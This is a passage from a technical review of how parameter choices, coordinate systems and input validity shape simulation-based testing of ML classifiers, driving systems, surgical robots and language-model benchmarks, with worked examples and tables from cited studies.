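| Share of points from 58 to 60 m | $2/50 = 4\%$ | $12\left(\frac{1}{58}-\frac{1}{60}\right) = 0.69\%$ |
| Chance that 100 random points all miss it | $0.96^{100} = 1.7\%$ | $0.9931^{100} = 50\%$ |

The second tester has an even chance of finding nothing, and would need about 590 pictures to reduce that risk to the first tester's 1.7 per cent. If the network failed between 10 and 12 metres, the second tester would be more likely to find the failures, because 20 per cent of their pictures would fall in that band, compared with 4 per cent of the first tester's. Neither scale suits every network, but inverse distance is a poor choice for the emergency brake because it puts 80 per cent of the pictures within the radar's 30-metre range.

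Low-discrepancy points don't solve this, because they are spread evenly only in the coordinate the tester chooses. If 100 points are equally spaced in distance, with a random starting offset, four land in the far band. If they are equally spaced in inverse distance instead, there is a 69 per cent chance that one lands there, and otherwise none does.

The choice of parameters also matters for inputs other than images. In *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the controller of a simulated eye-surgery robot that withdraws a needle through a fixed entry point. They described the needle's starting position in three coordinate systems and warned that the same sampling rule can produce different distributions of physical states in different coordinates.

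### The "most likely failure" moves too

Many testers want to know which failure is most likely, as well as whether one exists. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, define it as the failure with the highest probability density:

$$\arg\max_x\ p(x) \quad\text{such that } x \text{ makes the system fail.}$$

A density is a probability per unit of the coordinate, so stretching the axis unevenly can change where the density peaks. Suppose that in real traffic the distance to the car ahead has density $p_d(d) = 1/(d \ln 6)$ between 10 and 60 metres, so short distances are more common. Suppose also that the network fails in two bands of distance.

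| | Failures from 10 to 12 m | Failures from 58 to 60 m |
|---|---|---|
| Highest density per metre | **0.056** (at 10 m) | 0.0096 (at 58 m) |
| Highest density per unit of inverse distance | 6.7 (at 12 m) | **33.5** (at 60 m) |
| Probability of the band | 10.2% | 1.9% |

A tester working in metres reports a car at 10 metres as the most likely failure, while one working in inverse distance reports a car at 60 metres, even though the traffic and the network are the same. The probabilities in the last row don't depend on the coordinates, so they are safer to report. Corso and colleagues describe a search method that subtracts a multiple of $p(x)$ from the score it tries to minimise, so a change of coordinates would also change where it searches.

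Statisticians have long known that the peaks of a probability density can move when its variable is re-expressed. Cerquides (2021), in *Parametrization invariant interpretation of priors and posteriors*, gives an example with a coin whose chance of heads is $\theta$. One distribution over $\theta$ has two peaks, at 0 and 1. Plotted against $\arcsin\theta$, it has a single peak at $\theta = 0$, and against $1/\theta$, a single peak at $\theta = 1$. Changing metres to feet leaves the peaks at the same points because it stretches the whole axis equally, but a non-linear change moves them, as *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (2023) explains.

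Cerquides proposes fixing a reference measure, a standard way of measuring volume that everyone uses whatever their coordinates, and taking the density relative to it. For coins, a natural candidate comes from how easily two values of $\theta$ can be distinguished using data. A road scene with distance, brightness and rain has no obvious equivalent, so testers have to choose a measure and agree on it, such as "per metre" for distance.

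### Many settings, one picture

Fremont and colleagues noticed that X-Plane seemed to draw no rain until the rain setting reached about 25 per cent, so all lower settings would give the same dry picture if nothing else in the scene changed.

In a search over rain alone, with 100 settings spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, about 25 pictures would be copies of one another. If the network fails on the dry picture, the tester counts 25 failures where there is one. If it passes, the tester records 25 passes, most of them labelled "light rain", although the network was never shown a drop. The share of tests that a picture $x$ receives under even sampling is the volume of all the settings that produce it,

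$$\mathrm{vol}\{a \in A : \gamma(a) = x\},$$

which here is a quarter of the axis for the dry picture. Fremont and colleagues avoided this by giving "no rain" its own probability of two thirds and otherwise sampling the rain between 25 and 100 per cent. The weight of dry weather then became a choice they made openly, instead of a side effect of the simulator.

Lists of options have a similar problem. If the colours on offer are red, blue, dark blue and navy, three quarters of the cars will be some kind of blue.

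Jiang and colleagues point out that different motor commands can put a surgical needle in the same position. In a second experiment, they used an arm with seven joints, which can reach a given pose in several ways, and always chose the solution that moved the joints least. This removes duplicates of the same pose, but it would also hide any failure that occurs only when the arm reaches that pose in another way. A tester should therefore first check that the settings being merged are equivalent for the system.

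### Which situations count as neighbours

Random sampling doesn't use the distance between points, but surrogates and Gaussian processes do, and so does a genetic search, which makes small changes to promising points. Snoek, Swersky and colleagues (2014) explain in *Input Warping for Bayesian Optimization of Non-stationary Functions* that the usual Gaussian process kernels depend only on the difference between two points, so they treat a step of a given size the same everywhere on the axis. On a road, moving an object from 10 to 12 metres away may change the picture more than moving it 10 metres when it is farther away.

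The choice of parameter changes where interpolation puts the boundary between detected and missed cars. Suppose the network detects the car in a picture at 20 metres and misses it in one at 60 metres. Linear interpolation puts the boundary halfway between these two tests, which is 40 metres if the parameter is distance and 30 metres if it is inverse distance. With the same two pictures, the first map marks the car as missed only beyond 40 metres. The second marks it as missed throughout the band in which the brake relies on the camera.

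For a Gaussian process, we rescale each axis to run from 0 to 1 and use the correlation $e^{-(u-u')^2/0.08}$. This is the kernel from the earlier example of a car's sideways position, without its constant factor.

| Pair of distances | Correlation, even in distance | Correlation, even in inverse distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m and 12 m | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| 40 m and 60 m | 0.14 | 0.88 |

Suppose a first test at 40 metres gives a confidence of 0.9, and the tester's other assumptions are as before (an expected confidence of 0.7, give or take 0.2). If the search uses distance in metres, this test gives little information about 60 metres, and the lower confidence bound there is 0.33. If the search uses inverse distance, the bound is 0.69, because 40 and 60 metres are close together on that scale. The rule picks the point with the lowest bound, so the search using inverse distance will take longer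 to test the far end, where the failures were in the 58 to 60 metre example.

The choice of parameters also determines what a small change does to an input. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, describe a test road by the length of each segment and its angle to a fixed horizontal axis. Turning one segment by 10 degrees sharpens the bend at one end and relaxes the bend at the other, while the later segments keep their direction. If each angle were instead measured relative to the previous segment, the same change would alter only one bend and rotate the rest of the road. A genetic search would therefore try different roads in the two cases, even from the same starting road.

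The choice of coordinates also affects which failures a tester groups together, and so how many kinds of failure there appear to be. Suppose a tester finds failures at 10, 14, 50 and 60 metres, and groups those less than a tenth of the axis apart. If the axis is in metres, only the failures at 10 and 14 are grouped. If it is in inverse distance, only those at 50 and 60 are. Angles can also split a group. On an axis from −180 to 180 degrees, headings of 179 and −179 lie at opposite ends, although they differ by 2 degrees.

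### Would a better search or a realistic distribution fix this?

Two replies are each right about part of the problem. One is that an adaptive search will find the failures whatever the parameters. The other is that testers should sample situations in proportion to how often they occur in reality, so that they don't have to choose an arbitrary scale.

| Problem | Adaptive search | Realistic distribution |
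|---|---|---|
| Omitted quantity | No help | No help |
| Unsuitable range | Helps if the range is too wide | Helps if the range is too wide |
| Scale | Helps once it has a lead | Settles failure probabilities, but not the most likely failure |
| Repeated pictures | Can make it worse | Corrects the weights, but tests nothing new |
| Distances between points | Depends on them heavily | No help to methods that use distances |

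Adaptive search can work very well within the chosen space. Fremont and colleagues ran a cross-entropy search on a retrained version of TaxiNet. The stretch between 1,400 and 1,600 metres along the runway started with 10 per cent of the sampling probability and had 79 per cent after around 1,200 runs. With enough runs, a tester can therefore compensate for starting with a wide range. But the search needs a failure, or at least a falling score, to start from. In the inverse-distance example, half of all random searches of 100 pictures contain no failure. If the network's confidence drops sharply at 58 metres, the scores before that point would not guide the search there.

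The search may also concentrate on the wrong regions. On the 200-metre axis of the braking study, a search guided by the classifier's confidence would probably favour very distant cars, which are small and hard to recognise, even though they lie beyond the simulated range. The robustness value of the whole system would not steer a search towards them. With the rain setting, a failure on the dry picture would make every bucket below 25 per cent look promising, and a bandit sampler would keep sampling from those buckets.

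Adaptive searches rely on distances more than any other method does. Jiang and colleagues found that which kinds of failure their genetic search exposed still depended on the coordinates. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) reports one run that settled into one of two clusters of critical driving scenarios, and another that explored more and found both. Exploration helps, but which regions count as unexplored still depends on the coordinates the search uses.

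Snoek and colleagues' method partly corrects for a poor choice of parameters by learning from the results how to stretch and squeeze each axis. When they used it to tune learning algorithms, it reached good settings in fewer trials. Because the stretching keeps the points in order and treats each axis separately, it could learn to put distance on a logarithmic scale, but it could not join the two ends of an angle axis, which mark the same direction. It also cannot add a parameter, such as rain, that the space lacks.

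A realistic distribution deals with scale more thoroughly. If testers convert the density with the formula above whenever they change coordinates, each band of road gets the same share of random samples as before, and the estimated chance of failure stays the same. Testers still need a region of interest, because in ordinary traffic the car ahead is often more than 60 metres away, and a faithful sample would include many pictures that can't affect the simulated brake.

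Using a realistic distribution doesn't fix the rain problem either. Light rain does occur, so a realistic distribution gives it some probability, but the simulator produces dry images for those samples. The result would look like an estimate for light rain but would be based on dry images.

Both Corso and colleagues and *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) name data and expert knowledge as sources for the distribution. Where data are scarce, an expert has to guess the distribution instead of a tester guessing a range, though sampling "evenly between 10 and 60 metres" is also a guess about a distribution. Stating the distribution explicitly is still an improvement, because other people can check it against traffic records.

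### Checks that a tester can make

The easiest check is to generate a few pictures along each axis, holding everything else fixed, and label each with the real quantity. In the braking study, the last picture on the distance axis would have been labelled "200 metres", which is hard to overlook when the simulation stops at 60. With ten rain settings, two or three identical pictures would have revealed the threshold.

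To check whether the search omits a quantity that matters, it helps to list the quantities that stay fixed. The five layers of Zhong and colleagues are a reasonable checklist. The tester can then take some pictures the network got right and some it got wrong, change one fixed quantity at a time, and see whether any answers change. This method misses quantities that nobody has thought of and effects that need two changes at once.

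Repeating the search under a second parameterisation tests the scale and the distances together. With 100 random pictures, half sampled uniformly in distance and half in inverse distance, the chance of missing the band from 58 to 60 metres is 9 per cent. Sampling all 100 on the better scale would reduce that chance to 1.7 per cent, and sampling them all on the other would raise it to 50 per cent, but the tester usually doesn't know beforehand which scale is better. The tester should convert both sets of failures to metres before comparing them. If a cluster appears in only one set, the tester should sample that stretch of road more densely before dismissing it.

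Comparing the two halves can also reveal a mistake in the conversion to metres. If each result from the inverse-distance half is weighted by $d^2/600$, the two halves should give the same failure rate apart from chance. A large gap suggests that the tester has misunderstood what some coordinate means.

Both halves still use the same generation function, so testing with a second simulator or image generator is also useful. However, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco note that the same driving test can end differently in two simulators, and even in two runs of one simulator. A tester should therefore repeat a failure in the original simulator before drawing strong conclusions from its absence in another.

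Finally, a tester can count kinds of failure by what happened instead of by distance in the parameter space. Jiang and colleagues sorted failures by the regions that the needle tip passed through before its first violation. *DreamTest* (2026) groups records of how agents trained by reinforcement learning behaved, partly to check that a long list of failures isn't one failure repeated with small changes. For the emergency brake, a tester could record when the camera first detected the obstacle, whether the camera lost it again, and how fast the car was going when it hit the obstacle, none of which would change if an axis were rescaled.

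## How much has the choice of parameters mattered in experiments?

Few experiments have changed only the parameters of a search, and most of those tested whole driving or robot systems rather than classifiers. In a road-testing experiment, searching with a new set of learned parameters found 71 per cent more failures than the best search with the original parameters. In tests of a surgical robot, the choice of coordinates affected the kinds of failure found more than the total number. Random search exposed one kind of failure in one coordinate system and six in another.

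### Six descriptions of the same roads

A tester can describe a road by the points it passes through, by the control points of a Bézier curve, or by its curvature (how sharply it bends) at successive places. *Analysis of Road Representations in Search-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Castellano, Cetinkaya and Arcaini, 2021) compared six descriptions. It used each one to search for roads on which a simulated car would drive out of its lane, then looked at how many failures it triggered and how varied the roads were. According to *Representation Improvement in Latent Space for Search-Based Testing of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Humeniuk and Khomh, 2025), a list of curvatures did better than descriptions based on Bézier curves and Catmull-Rom splines (smooth curves drawn through given points). Their account doesn't give the size of the advantage.

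To turn a list of curvatures $\kappa_0, \kappa_1, \ldots$ into a road, a program takes steps of equal length $s$ and turns a little at each one:

$$\phi_{i+1} = \phi_i + \kappa_i s, \qquad (x_{i+1}, y_{i+1}) = (x_i, y_i) + s\,(\cos\phi_{i+1}, \sin\phi_{i+1}).$$

Here $\phi$ is the road's heading. A curvature of zero gives a straight stretch, and 0.05 per metre gives a bend with a radius of 20 metres. Test roads must not bend too sharply, cross themselves or leave the map. With curvatures, the rule about sharp bends is just a limit on each number, whereas moving one point of a road sideways can easily create a kink. Roads built from curvatures can still cross themselves or leave the map. In *Diversity-guided Search Exploration for Self-driving Cars Test Generation through Frenet Space Encoding*, Blattner, Kehrer and colleagues (2024) put the share of valid roads from Frenetic, a tool that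 uses curvatures, at about half.

Frenetic also took part in a 2021 contest between testing tools. Arcaini, Castellano and colleagues (2021) report in *Targeting failures with scenario generation* that it had one of the best failure detection rates and produced the most varied tests. But an entry that built its roads from Bézier curves exposed the most failures. The entries differed in their search methods as well as their road descriptions, so we can't tell from the contest which description is better.

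Other differences between tools can matter much more than the choice of parameters. Blattner and colleagues reported an average of 509 failing tests in two hours, against 20 to 25 for Frenetic. Both tools describe roads by curvature, so the choice of parameters can't explain the twentyfold gap. Blattner and colleagues had trained a network on 12,561 stretches of road to predict where the car would leave its lane, and used its predictions to choose the tests. They also used a newer version of the simulator, and took Frenetic's figures from the contest instead of running it again. They had generated their pool of 1,174 roads beforehand, so their two hours covered only the simulations.

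### Separating the representation from its training data

Humeniuk and Khomh let a neural network learn the parameters. Their method, RILaST, trains a variational autoencoder on 10,000 tests. This network is an encoder and decoder whose codes roughly follow a normal distribution. RILaST then runs a genetic search for failures in the space of these codes. In their main result, it found 3 to 4.6 times as many failures as baseline methods, but the increase reflects both the new representation and the tests that the network learned from.

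The experiments used two systems. One was a simulated drone that had to stay more than 1.5 metres from up to three box-shaped obstacles, together described by 19 numbers. The other was a simulated car on roads described by 17 curvatures. Each search was limited to 200 simulations for the drone or two hours for the car, and was repeated at least ten times. The latent spaces had as many dimensions as the original ones, so searching fewer dimensions cannot explain the gains.

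A second experiment compared three search spaces with the same budgets:

- the original parameters;
- a latent space learned from random tests;
- a latent space learned from tests that looked difficult.

A rule that needed little computation picked out the tests that looked difficult. For the car, it favoured roads with a very sharp bend, and for the drone, it favoured obstacles that forced a path-planning program to take a long detour. Nobody had run these tests in the full simulator, so the network learned from tests that were only likely to fail.

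The figures below compare the best search method in each space. The drone's 1.03 follows from the other two figures in its column.

| Change | Failures, drone | Failures, car |
|---|---|---|
| From original parameters to a latent space learned from random tests | × 1.03 | × 1.71 |
| From random to difficult-looking training tests | × 3.48 | × 2.4 |
| Both changes together | × 3.6 | × 4.14 |

For the drone, almost all of the gain came from the training tests. For the car, the new representation also helped, but less than the training tests did.

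A tester can also use the quick rule without a latent space. AmbieGen, an earlier tool, searches the original parameters and simulates only the tests that score well on the rule. RILaST found 4.64 times as many drone failures as a plain genetic search but only 1.59 times as many as AmbieGen, so filtering with the rule alone nearly tripled the plain search's total. For the car, RILaST found three times as many failures as AmbieGen, so the latent space seems to have been more useful there.

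Even the 71 per cent gain for the car isn't due only to the representation. A genetic search needs rules for altering and combining tests. Humeniuk and Khomh tried rules written for the problem, such as reversing the order of the bends or adding an obstacle, and general-purpose rules that work on any list of numbers. The best search of the original road parameters used the problem-specific rules, while the best search of the latent space used the general ones. If both searches use the problem-specific rules, the published ratios imply a gain of only about 19 per cent for the car and a loss of about 40 per cent for the drone. This makes sense, since reversing a latent code doesn't reverse a road. A tester who changes the parameters will probably have to change the search rules too, and it is hard to say how much of the result is due to each.

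The budgets also leave out preparation time. Collecting the difficult-looking roads took about 0.9 hours, and training the network took nine minutes. If the original search had received that extra hour and kept finding failures at the same rate, the advantage of 4.14 would have shrunk to about 2.7. This time matters less if the tester reuses the latent space, for example on each new version of the driving software.

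One competing tool, TUMB, found a third more drone failures than RILaST, but the average difference between its failing tests was less than half that between RILaST's. Humeniuk and Khomh calculated this difference from the obstacle layouts, assuming that different layouts would make the drone behave differently.

### Do varied inputs produce varied behaviour?

There is now good evidence that sets of geometrically varied roads produce more varied driving. Klikovits, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *Does road diversity really matter in testing automated driving systems?*, compared 53 measures of how varied a set of roads is, using more than 97,000 roads and the recorded drives of two driving programs. The best measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the variety of driving behaviour and took little time to compute.

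*Does Road Diversity Really Matter in Testing Automated Driving Systems?* (2022), the plan that the researchers published beforehand, explains how they measured behaviour. The simulator recorded the car's speed, acceleration, braking, steering and sideways position about ten times a second. The researchers reduced each drive to 20 numbers and measured the distance between drives in that 20-dimensional space. When comparing the roads themselves, they ignored location and direction, so a straight road running north counted as the same as an equally long one running east. Otherwise a tester could make a set of roads look more varied just by rotating some of them.

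This result supports choosing varied roads when the tester knows nothing about where the failures are. But the study measured ordinary driving as well as failures, and a set of tests can cover many styles of driving and still miss a rare kind of crash.

Jiang and colleagues compared three coordinate systems in a surgical-robot experiment, keeping the simulator and the definition of a failure the same. The needle had to leave a simulated eye through the entry port without touching the surrounding tissue. They described its starting position by the x, y and z position of its tip; by two angles and an insertion depth, which they call task coordinates; and by the directions along which a set of motor settings varies most, found by principal component analysis (PCA). Random and genetic search each ran four times in each coordinate system, with 4,603 tests per run. A third method, traversal, worked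 through a grid of 119 by 119 by 7 points in each coordinate system and skipped the impossible positions.

Jiang and colleagues compared coverage by dividing the possible starting positions into 5,075 cells and counting how many each search visited. The failures fell into seven kinds according to the path of the needle's tip.

| Search | Coordinates | Tests | Failures | Kinds of failure | Cells visited |
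|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | x, y, z | 18,412 | 943 | 1 | 51.0% |
| Random | Task | 18,412 | 624 | 6 | 52.2% |
| Random | PCA | 18,412 | 409 | 1 | 50.0% |
| Traversal | x, y, z | 3,846 | 384 | 3 | 47.8% |
| Traversal | Task | 5,075 | 458 | 3 | 100% |
| Traversal | PCA | 30,027 | 1,000 | 2 | 55.6% |
| Genetic | x, y, z | 18,412 | 12,526 | 2 | 21.3% |
| Genetic | Task | 18,412 | 16,477 | 7 | 11.7% |
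| Genetic | PCA | 18,412 | 14,408 | 2 | 9.3% |

The coverage figures for random and genetic search are averages over the four runs.

In the first two rows, the task coordinates produced fewer failures than x, y and z (624 against 943) but more kinds of failure. A tester who compared only the totals would choose x, y and z. All 943 of those failures were of the same kind, in which the tip went straight from inside the eye into forbidden tissue. The task coordinates produced 609 failures of that kind and 15 of five rarer kinds. In some of those, the needle had already passed safely through the port before it went wrong.

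Only fifteen rare failures turned up in 18,412 tests, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the x, y and z search had been just as likely to produce them, its chance of finding none would have been about 1 in 3 million. The count of six kinds is less certain, because some kinds appeared in only one or two cases.

Part of the difference may come from how the test points were distributed. If a tester spreads points evenly through a narrow cone whose tip is at the entry port, only $(1/7)^3$, or 0.3 per cent, lie in the shallowest seventh of its depth. Drawing the depth evenly would put 14 per cent there. A search in x, y and z would therefore rarely start with the needle near the port, and could easily miss failures that begin there. Its overall coverage could still be fairly high, because it would visit more of the deep cells.

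The x, y and z coordinates also produced many impossible starting positions, and a program had to reject 95 per cent of the candidates. Because this happened before the simulations began, the rejected candidates didn't use any of the simulation budget. Generating all the tests took only about 12 seconds.

The task coordinates had little advantage with traversal, which visited every cell in those coordinates but found only three of the seven kinds of failure, the same number as in x, y and z. Two starting positions in the same cell can lead to different failures, so one test per cell can miss some kinds. The genetic search visited far fewer cells and found all seven kinds in task coordinates. However, Jiang and colleagues had used earlier results to guide it toward areas where failures were likely.

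### Pose, camera and light in tests of classifiers

Studies of classifiers have mostly changed which quantities vary rather than how the tester describes them. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, rendered three-dimensional models of familiar objects and varied their position and rotation. The classifiers recognised these objects in their usual poses but misclassified them in 97 per cent of the pose space. AlexNet also failed on 99.9 per cent of the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified, so the failures were not peculiar to one network. Photographs usually show buses upright, so an ordinary test set holds their rotation nearly fixed and misses most of these failures.

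The 97 per cent figure depends on counting all rotations equally, including many that a camera on a road would almost never record. It would be much lower if the tester allowed only small tilts. It is a good measure of how many failures a test with a fixed pose can miss, but a poor estimate of how often the classifier would fail in use.

Unfamiliar poses can't be the whole explanation, though. Madan, Sasaki and colleagues (2021), in *Small in-distribution changes in 3D perspective and lighting fool both CNNs and Transformers*, trained networks on half a million rendered pictures in which the camera and lights varied without bias. They then searched within the range of the training data, starting from pictures the networks classified correctly. When the search could move the camera, it found a misclassified picture nearby in 71 per cent of cases, with a change of less than 3.6 per cent in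 the parameters. When it could change only the lighting, it succeeded in 33 per cent of cases and needed changes of up to 11.6 per cent. A tester who varied only the lighting would therefore have thought the networks considerably more reliable than one who moved the camera.

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* compared grid and gradient searches and showed that, when there are only a few parameters, the search method can matter as much as which parameters are chosen. The networks in these experiments are old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models.

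A more recent experiment kept the parameters fixed and changed which inputs the search treated as neighbours. *Where World Models Break* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested world models, which predict what will happen after a robot or game character acts. In its largest test, on a simulated pushing task, each search could try 64 of 12,016 possible starting conditions. Random search found a prediction error above a set threshold in 7 of 64 runs, and a Gaussian-process search did so in 26. A combined method, which also tried changing one named quantity at a time, did so in 35.

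The gap between 26 and 35 runs could be due to chance ($p = 0.061$). Shi and colleagues found that changing one quantity at a time helped most when the inputs combined different types of quantity that affected one another. In spaces with few dimensions, or with quantities all of one type, a standard search was sometimes better. In the RILaST results, the best way of altering a test also depended on the space.

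### Prompt formats and scoring

Prompt format is a parameter that testers of language models often leave fixed. For example, a question can begin with "Question:" or "QUESTION", and the answer can follow a space or a new line, without changing which answer is correct. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) sampled plausible formats for each task and reported the gap between the worst and best accuracy. With LLaMA-2-13B, the gap reached 76 percentage points. Larger models, more worked examples in the prompt and additional training to follow instructions did not remove the sensitivity.

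The 76-point range is the most extreme case, and ranges tend to widen as the tester samples more formats. Even so, a tester who used one format for every question could have reported a very good or very bad result for the same model and task, depending on the format.

Some of the measured sensitivity to prompt format comes from how testers score answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. One common scoring method compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers, and another looks for an exact string of words. Either can mark a correct answer wrong if a new format leads the model to phrase it differently. When Hua and colleagues had another language model judge the meaning of the answers, the results varied much less between templates.

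That study used different models and templates from those of Sclar and colleagues, so its result doesn't show that the 76-point gap was an artefact. It does give testers a good reason to read some of the failing answers before blaming the prompt format. If many of those answers are correct but oddly phrased, the search has found weaknesses in the scoring program.

### Where the results can be compared

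These experiments count different things, so it would be a mistake to rank the effects by size.

| Experiment | What changed | What counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Castellano and colleagues | Description of the road | The simulated car leaves its lane |
| Humeniuk and Khomh | Search space, its training tests and the search rules | The car leaves its lane, or the drone flies too close to an obstacle |
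| Jiang and colleagues | Coordinates and search method | The needle enters forbidden tissue, or the simulation crashes |
| Alcorn and colleagues | Pose of an object | A wrong label |
| Madan and colleagues | Camera or lighting | A wrong label |
| Shi and colleagues | Search method and choice of neighbours | A large prediction error |
| Sclar and colleagues | Prompt format | A wrong answer, measured as lost accuracy |

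The first three measure failures of a whole system. The driving program that Humeniuk and Khomh tested has the shape of the entire road in advance and doesn't need a camera, so none of its failures came from misclassifying a picture. Their results are good evidence about searching for failures, but only indirect evidence about how many misclassified pictures other parameters would reveal. Klikovits and colleagues measured the variety of driving and didn't use failure counts.

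The experiments also had different budgets, such as two hours of driving simulations, 200 drone flights or 64 queries to a world model. Each is a sensible limit for its kind of test, but they can't be converted into one another. In the needle experiment, several coordinate systems shared a budget, and the one in which random search found the most failures was not the one with the most kinds of failure.

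None of these experiments isolates the effect of scale on a classifier. A tester could isolate it by using the same classifier, renderer and range of distances throughout, and sampling evenly in metres for half the pictures and evenly in inverse distance for the other half. A few thousand pictures would be enough to see whether the large differences calculated for the 58 to 60 metre example also occur with a real network.

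## Are the misclassified inputs real failures?

A search reports a failure whenever the model's answer differs from the label the test assumes. Some of these reports are false because the test is at fault, not the model. This can happen in three ways.

- **The input is not valid.** Nobody could say what the picture shows, for example because the tester turned the brightness down until only a black rectangle was left. The classifier still has to return one of its labels, so its answer means very little.
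- **The correct label has changed.** The picture is clear, but it no longer shows what the tester thinks it shows. An image editor that was told to add fog might paint over the car, and "no car" would then be the right answer.
- **The failure is an artefact.** The picture is clear and the label is right, but the model fails because of something peculiar to the generator or simulator, such as the way it draws shadows. The model would get a real photograph of the same scene right.

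People can spot an invalid picture or a changed label by looking. Artefacts are harder to find because the picture may look fine, so the tester needs some comparison with the real world.

### Asking people what the pictures show

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) had people examine pictures that a classifier had already misclassified. They call an input valid if a person who knows the field can confidently give it one of the task's labels. A valid input can be unrealistic, since a digitally altered dog may look very strange and still obviously be an animal.

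The pictures came from five test generators. DeepXplore changes the brightness or adds small patches, and DLFuzz adds faint noise. Sinvad, one of the older methods that Duan and colleagues compared with LATTE, changes a generative model's latent vector. Feature Perturbations changes the output of a generative model's early layers. DeepJanus converts a digit to an outline, moves the outline's control points and redraws it.

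Each generator produced 100 misclassified handwritten digits and 100 misclassified house numbers, all of which were supposed to show a 5. Four of them also produced 20 misclassified photographs of pizza. DeepJanus did not, because it needs an outline model and Riccio and Tonella found no good one for photographs. Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 assessors online and showed each picture to two of them. For the digits, the assessors chose one of the ten possible labels or said that the picture showed no digit at all. Riccio and Tonella discarded the pictures on which the two assessors disagreed.

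Two programs also checked the pictures' validity automatically. Each trains an autoencoder on the classifier's training pictures and measures how well it reconstructs a new one, on the assumption that it will reconstruct unfamiliar pictures badly. On average, 84 per cent of the pictures passed, and the programs' results matched human judgments 78 per cent of the time.

The programs made large errors in both directions, which these averages hide. People accepted 81 per cent of DeepXplore's handwritten digits, but the programs accepted only 35 per cent, because every training picture had a pure black background and DeepXplore's often did not. The programs accepted all of Sinvad's photographs, but of the ten that people agreed about, people rejected four. Riccio and Tonella describe the rejected pictures as incoherent patches of unrelated elements. An autoencoder trained on a huge variety of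 photographs can reconstruct such a patchwork quite well, because each small piece resembles something in its training data.

### House numbers that stopped being fives

The most telling result concerns Sinvad's house numbers. Both programs passed all 100. The assessors agreed about 74 of them, and judged 67 of those (90 per cent) to be valid house numbers. But only 9 per cent of the 67 still showed a 5. One had become a 1, for example. So a raw count of 100 failures contains

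$$100 \times 0.74 \times 0.90 \times 0.09 \approx 6$$

that people confirmed.

The number of genuine failures is uncertain because 26 of the pictures are disputed. It is about 8 if those pictures resemble the other 74, and only 32 even if all of them are genuine failures.

The automatic checks can't catch this problem, because a good picture of a 1 looks just like the training data. A high validity score from people doesn't help either, unless the tester also asks them which digit they see.

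The network could still have misclassified some of the 61 pictures whose labels changed. If a picture now shows a 1, an answer of 7 is wrong, but an answer of 1 is correct and the search has miscounted it as a failure. The tester can check this without extra work by comparing the network's answer with the digit the assessors named instead of the seed's label.

Multiplying out the published figures in the same way gives the approximate number of confirmed failures for each generator.

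| Generator | Handwritten digits, out of 100 | House numbers, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 69 | 41 |
| DLFuzz | 98 | 35 |
| Sinvad | 56 | 6 |
| Feature Perturbations | 50 | 28 |
| DeepJanus | 89 | 4 |

All five generators have the same raw count of misclassified inputs. After the check, their counts differ by a factor of ten on house numbers, and DeepJanus ranks second on handwritten digits but last on house numbers.

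Some of the label loss on house numbers may come from the original pictures rather than the generators. DLFuzz makes only faint changes, yet just half of its valid house numbers kept their label. These pictures are only 32 pixels across and often include neighbouring digits, so people may misread even an unaltered one. Including some unaltered pictures in a repeat of the study would measure this. The study also started from a single digit and a single kind of photograph, so the exact percentages could be quite different for other classes.

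### Which generative models keep the label?

Sinvad and Feature Perturbations differ in several ways, so it is hard to tell how much depends on the generative model. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) used the same search method to compare variational autoencoders (VAEs), GANs and the diffusion model Stable Diffusion, which they had tuned on each task's images.

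The search starts from a latent vector whose picture the classifier labels correctly, and makes 25 variants by adding random noise. It scores each variant by

$$\text{confidence in the expected label} - \text{highest confidence in any other label},$$

keeps the variants with the lowest scores, recombines and mutates them, and stops when a score falls below zero or after 250 rounds. Each model had 100 starting vectors per task, though the researchers could use only those whose first picture the classifier got right. They had 364 people assess the results, again with two for each picture.

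The table gives the number of misclassified pictures that people confirmed as valid and correctly labelled, using the larger of two step sizes.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| House numbers | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| Small colour pictures (CIFAR-10) | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| Photographs of teddy bears | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
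| Photographs of pizza | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

Diffusion was clearly best on the last three tasks, where people confirmed 59 per cent of its failures, compared with 28 per cent for the GANs. It was worst on the two tasks with digits, at 9 per cent. Maryam and colleagues suggest that a model first trained on colour pictures adapts poorly to simple grey ones. The VAE had a respectable share of confirmed failures on photographs, but only because so few of its pictures reached the people checking them. For example, the classifier recognised only 14 of its 100 starting pictures of teddy bears.

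These results favour diffusion for the emergency brake, whose camera records complicated colour scenes. Diffusion is slow, taking about two seconds per photograph compared with a fiftieth of a second for the GAN. Its pictures also need checking, because 36 of the 82 valid ones turned into something other than a teddy bear, even though the prompt specified a teddy bear throughout the search.

### How far to move

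A tester who barely changes a picture will rarely fool the network, while one who changes it a lot may turn it into a picture of something else. Suppose the tester moves $n$ seeds a distance $t$. A share $q(t)$ of them become misclassified, and a share $r(t)$ of those are still valid and still have their original label. The number of real failures is then

$$n \, q(t) \, r(t).$$

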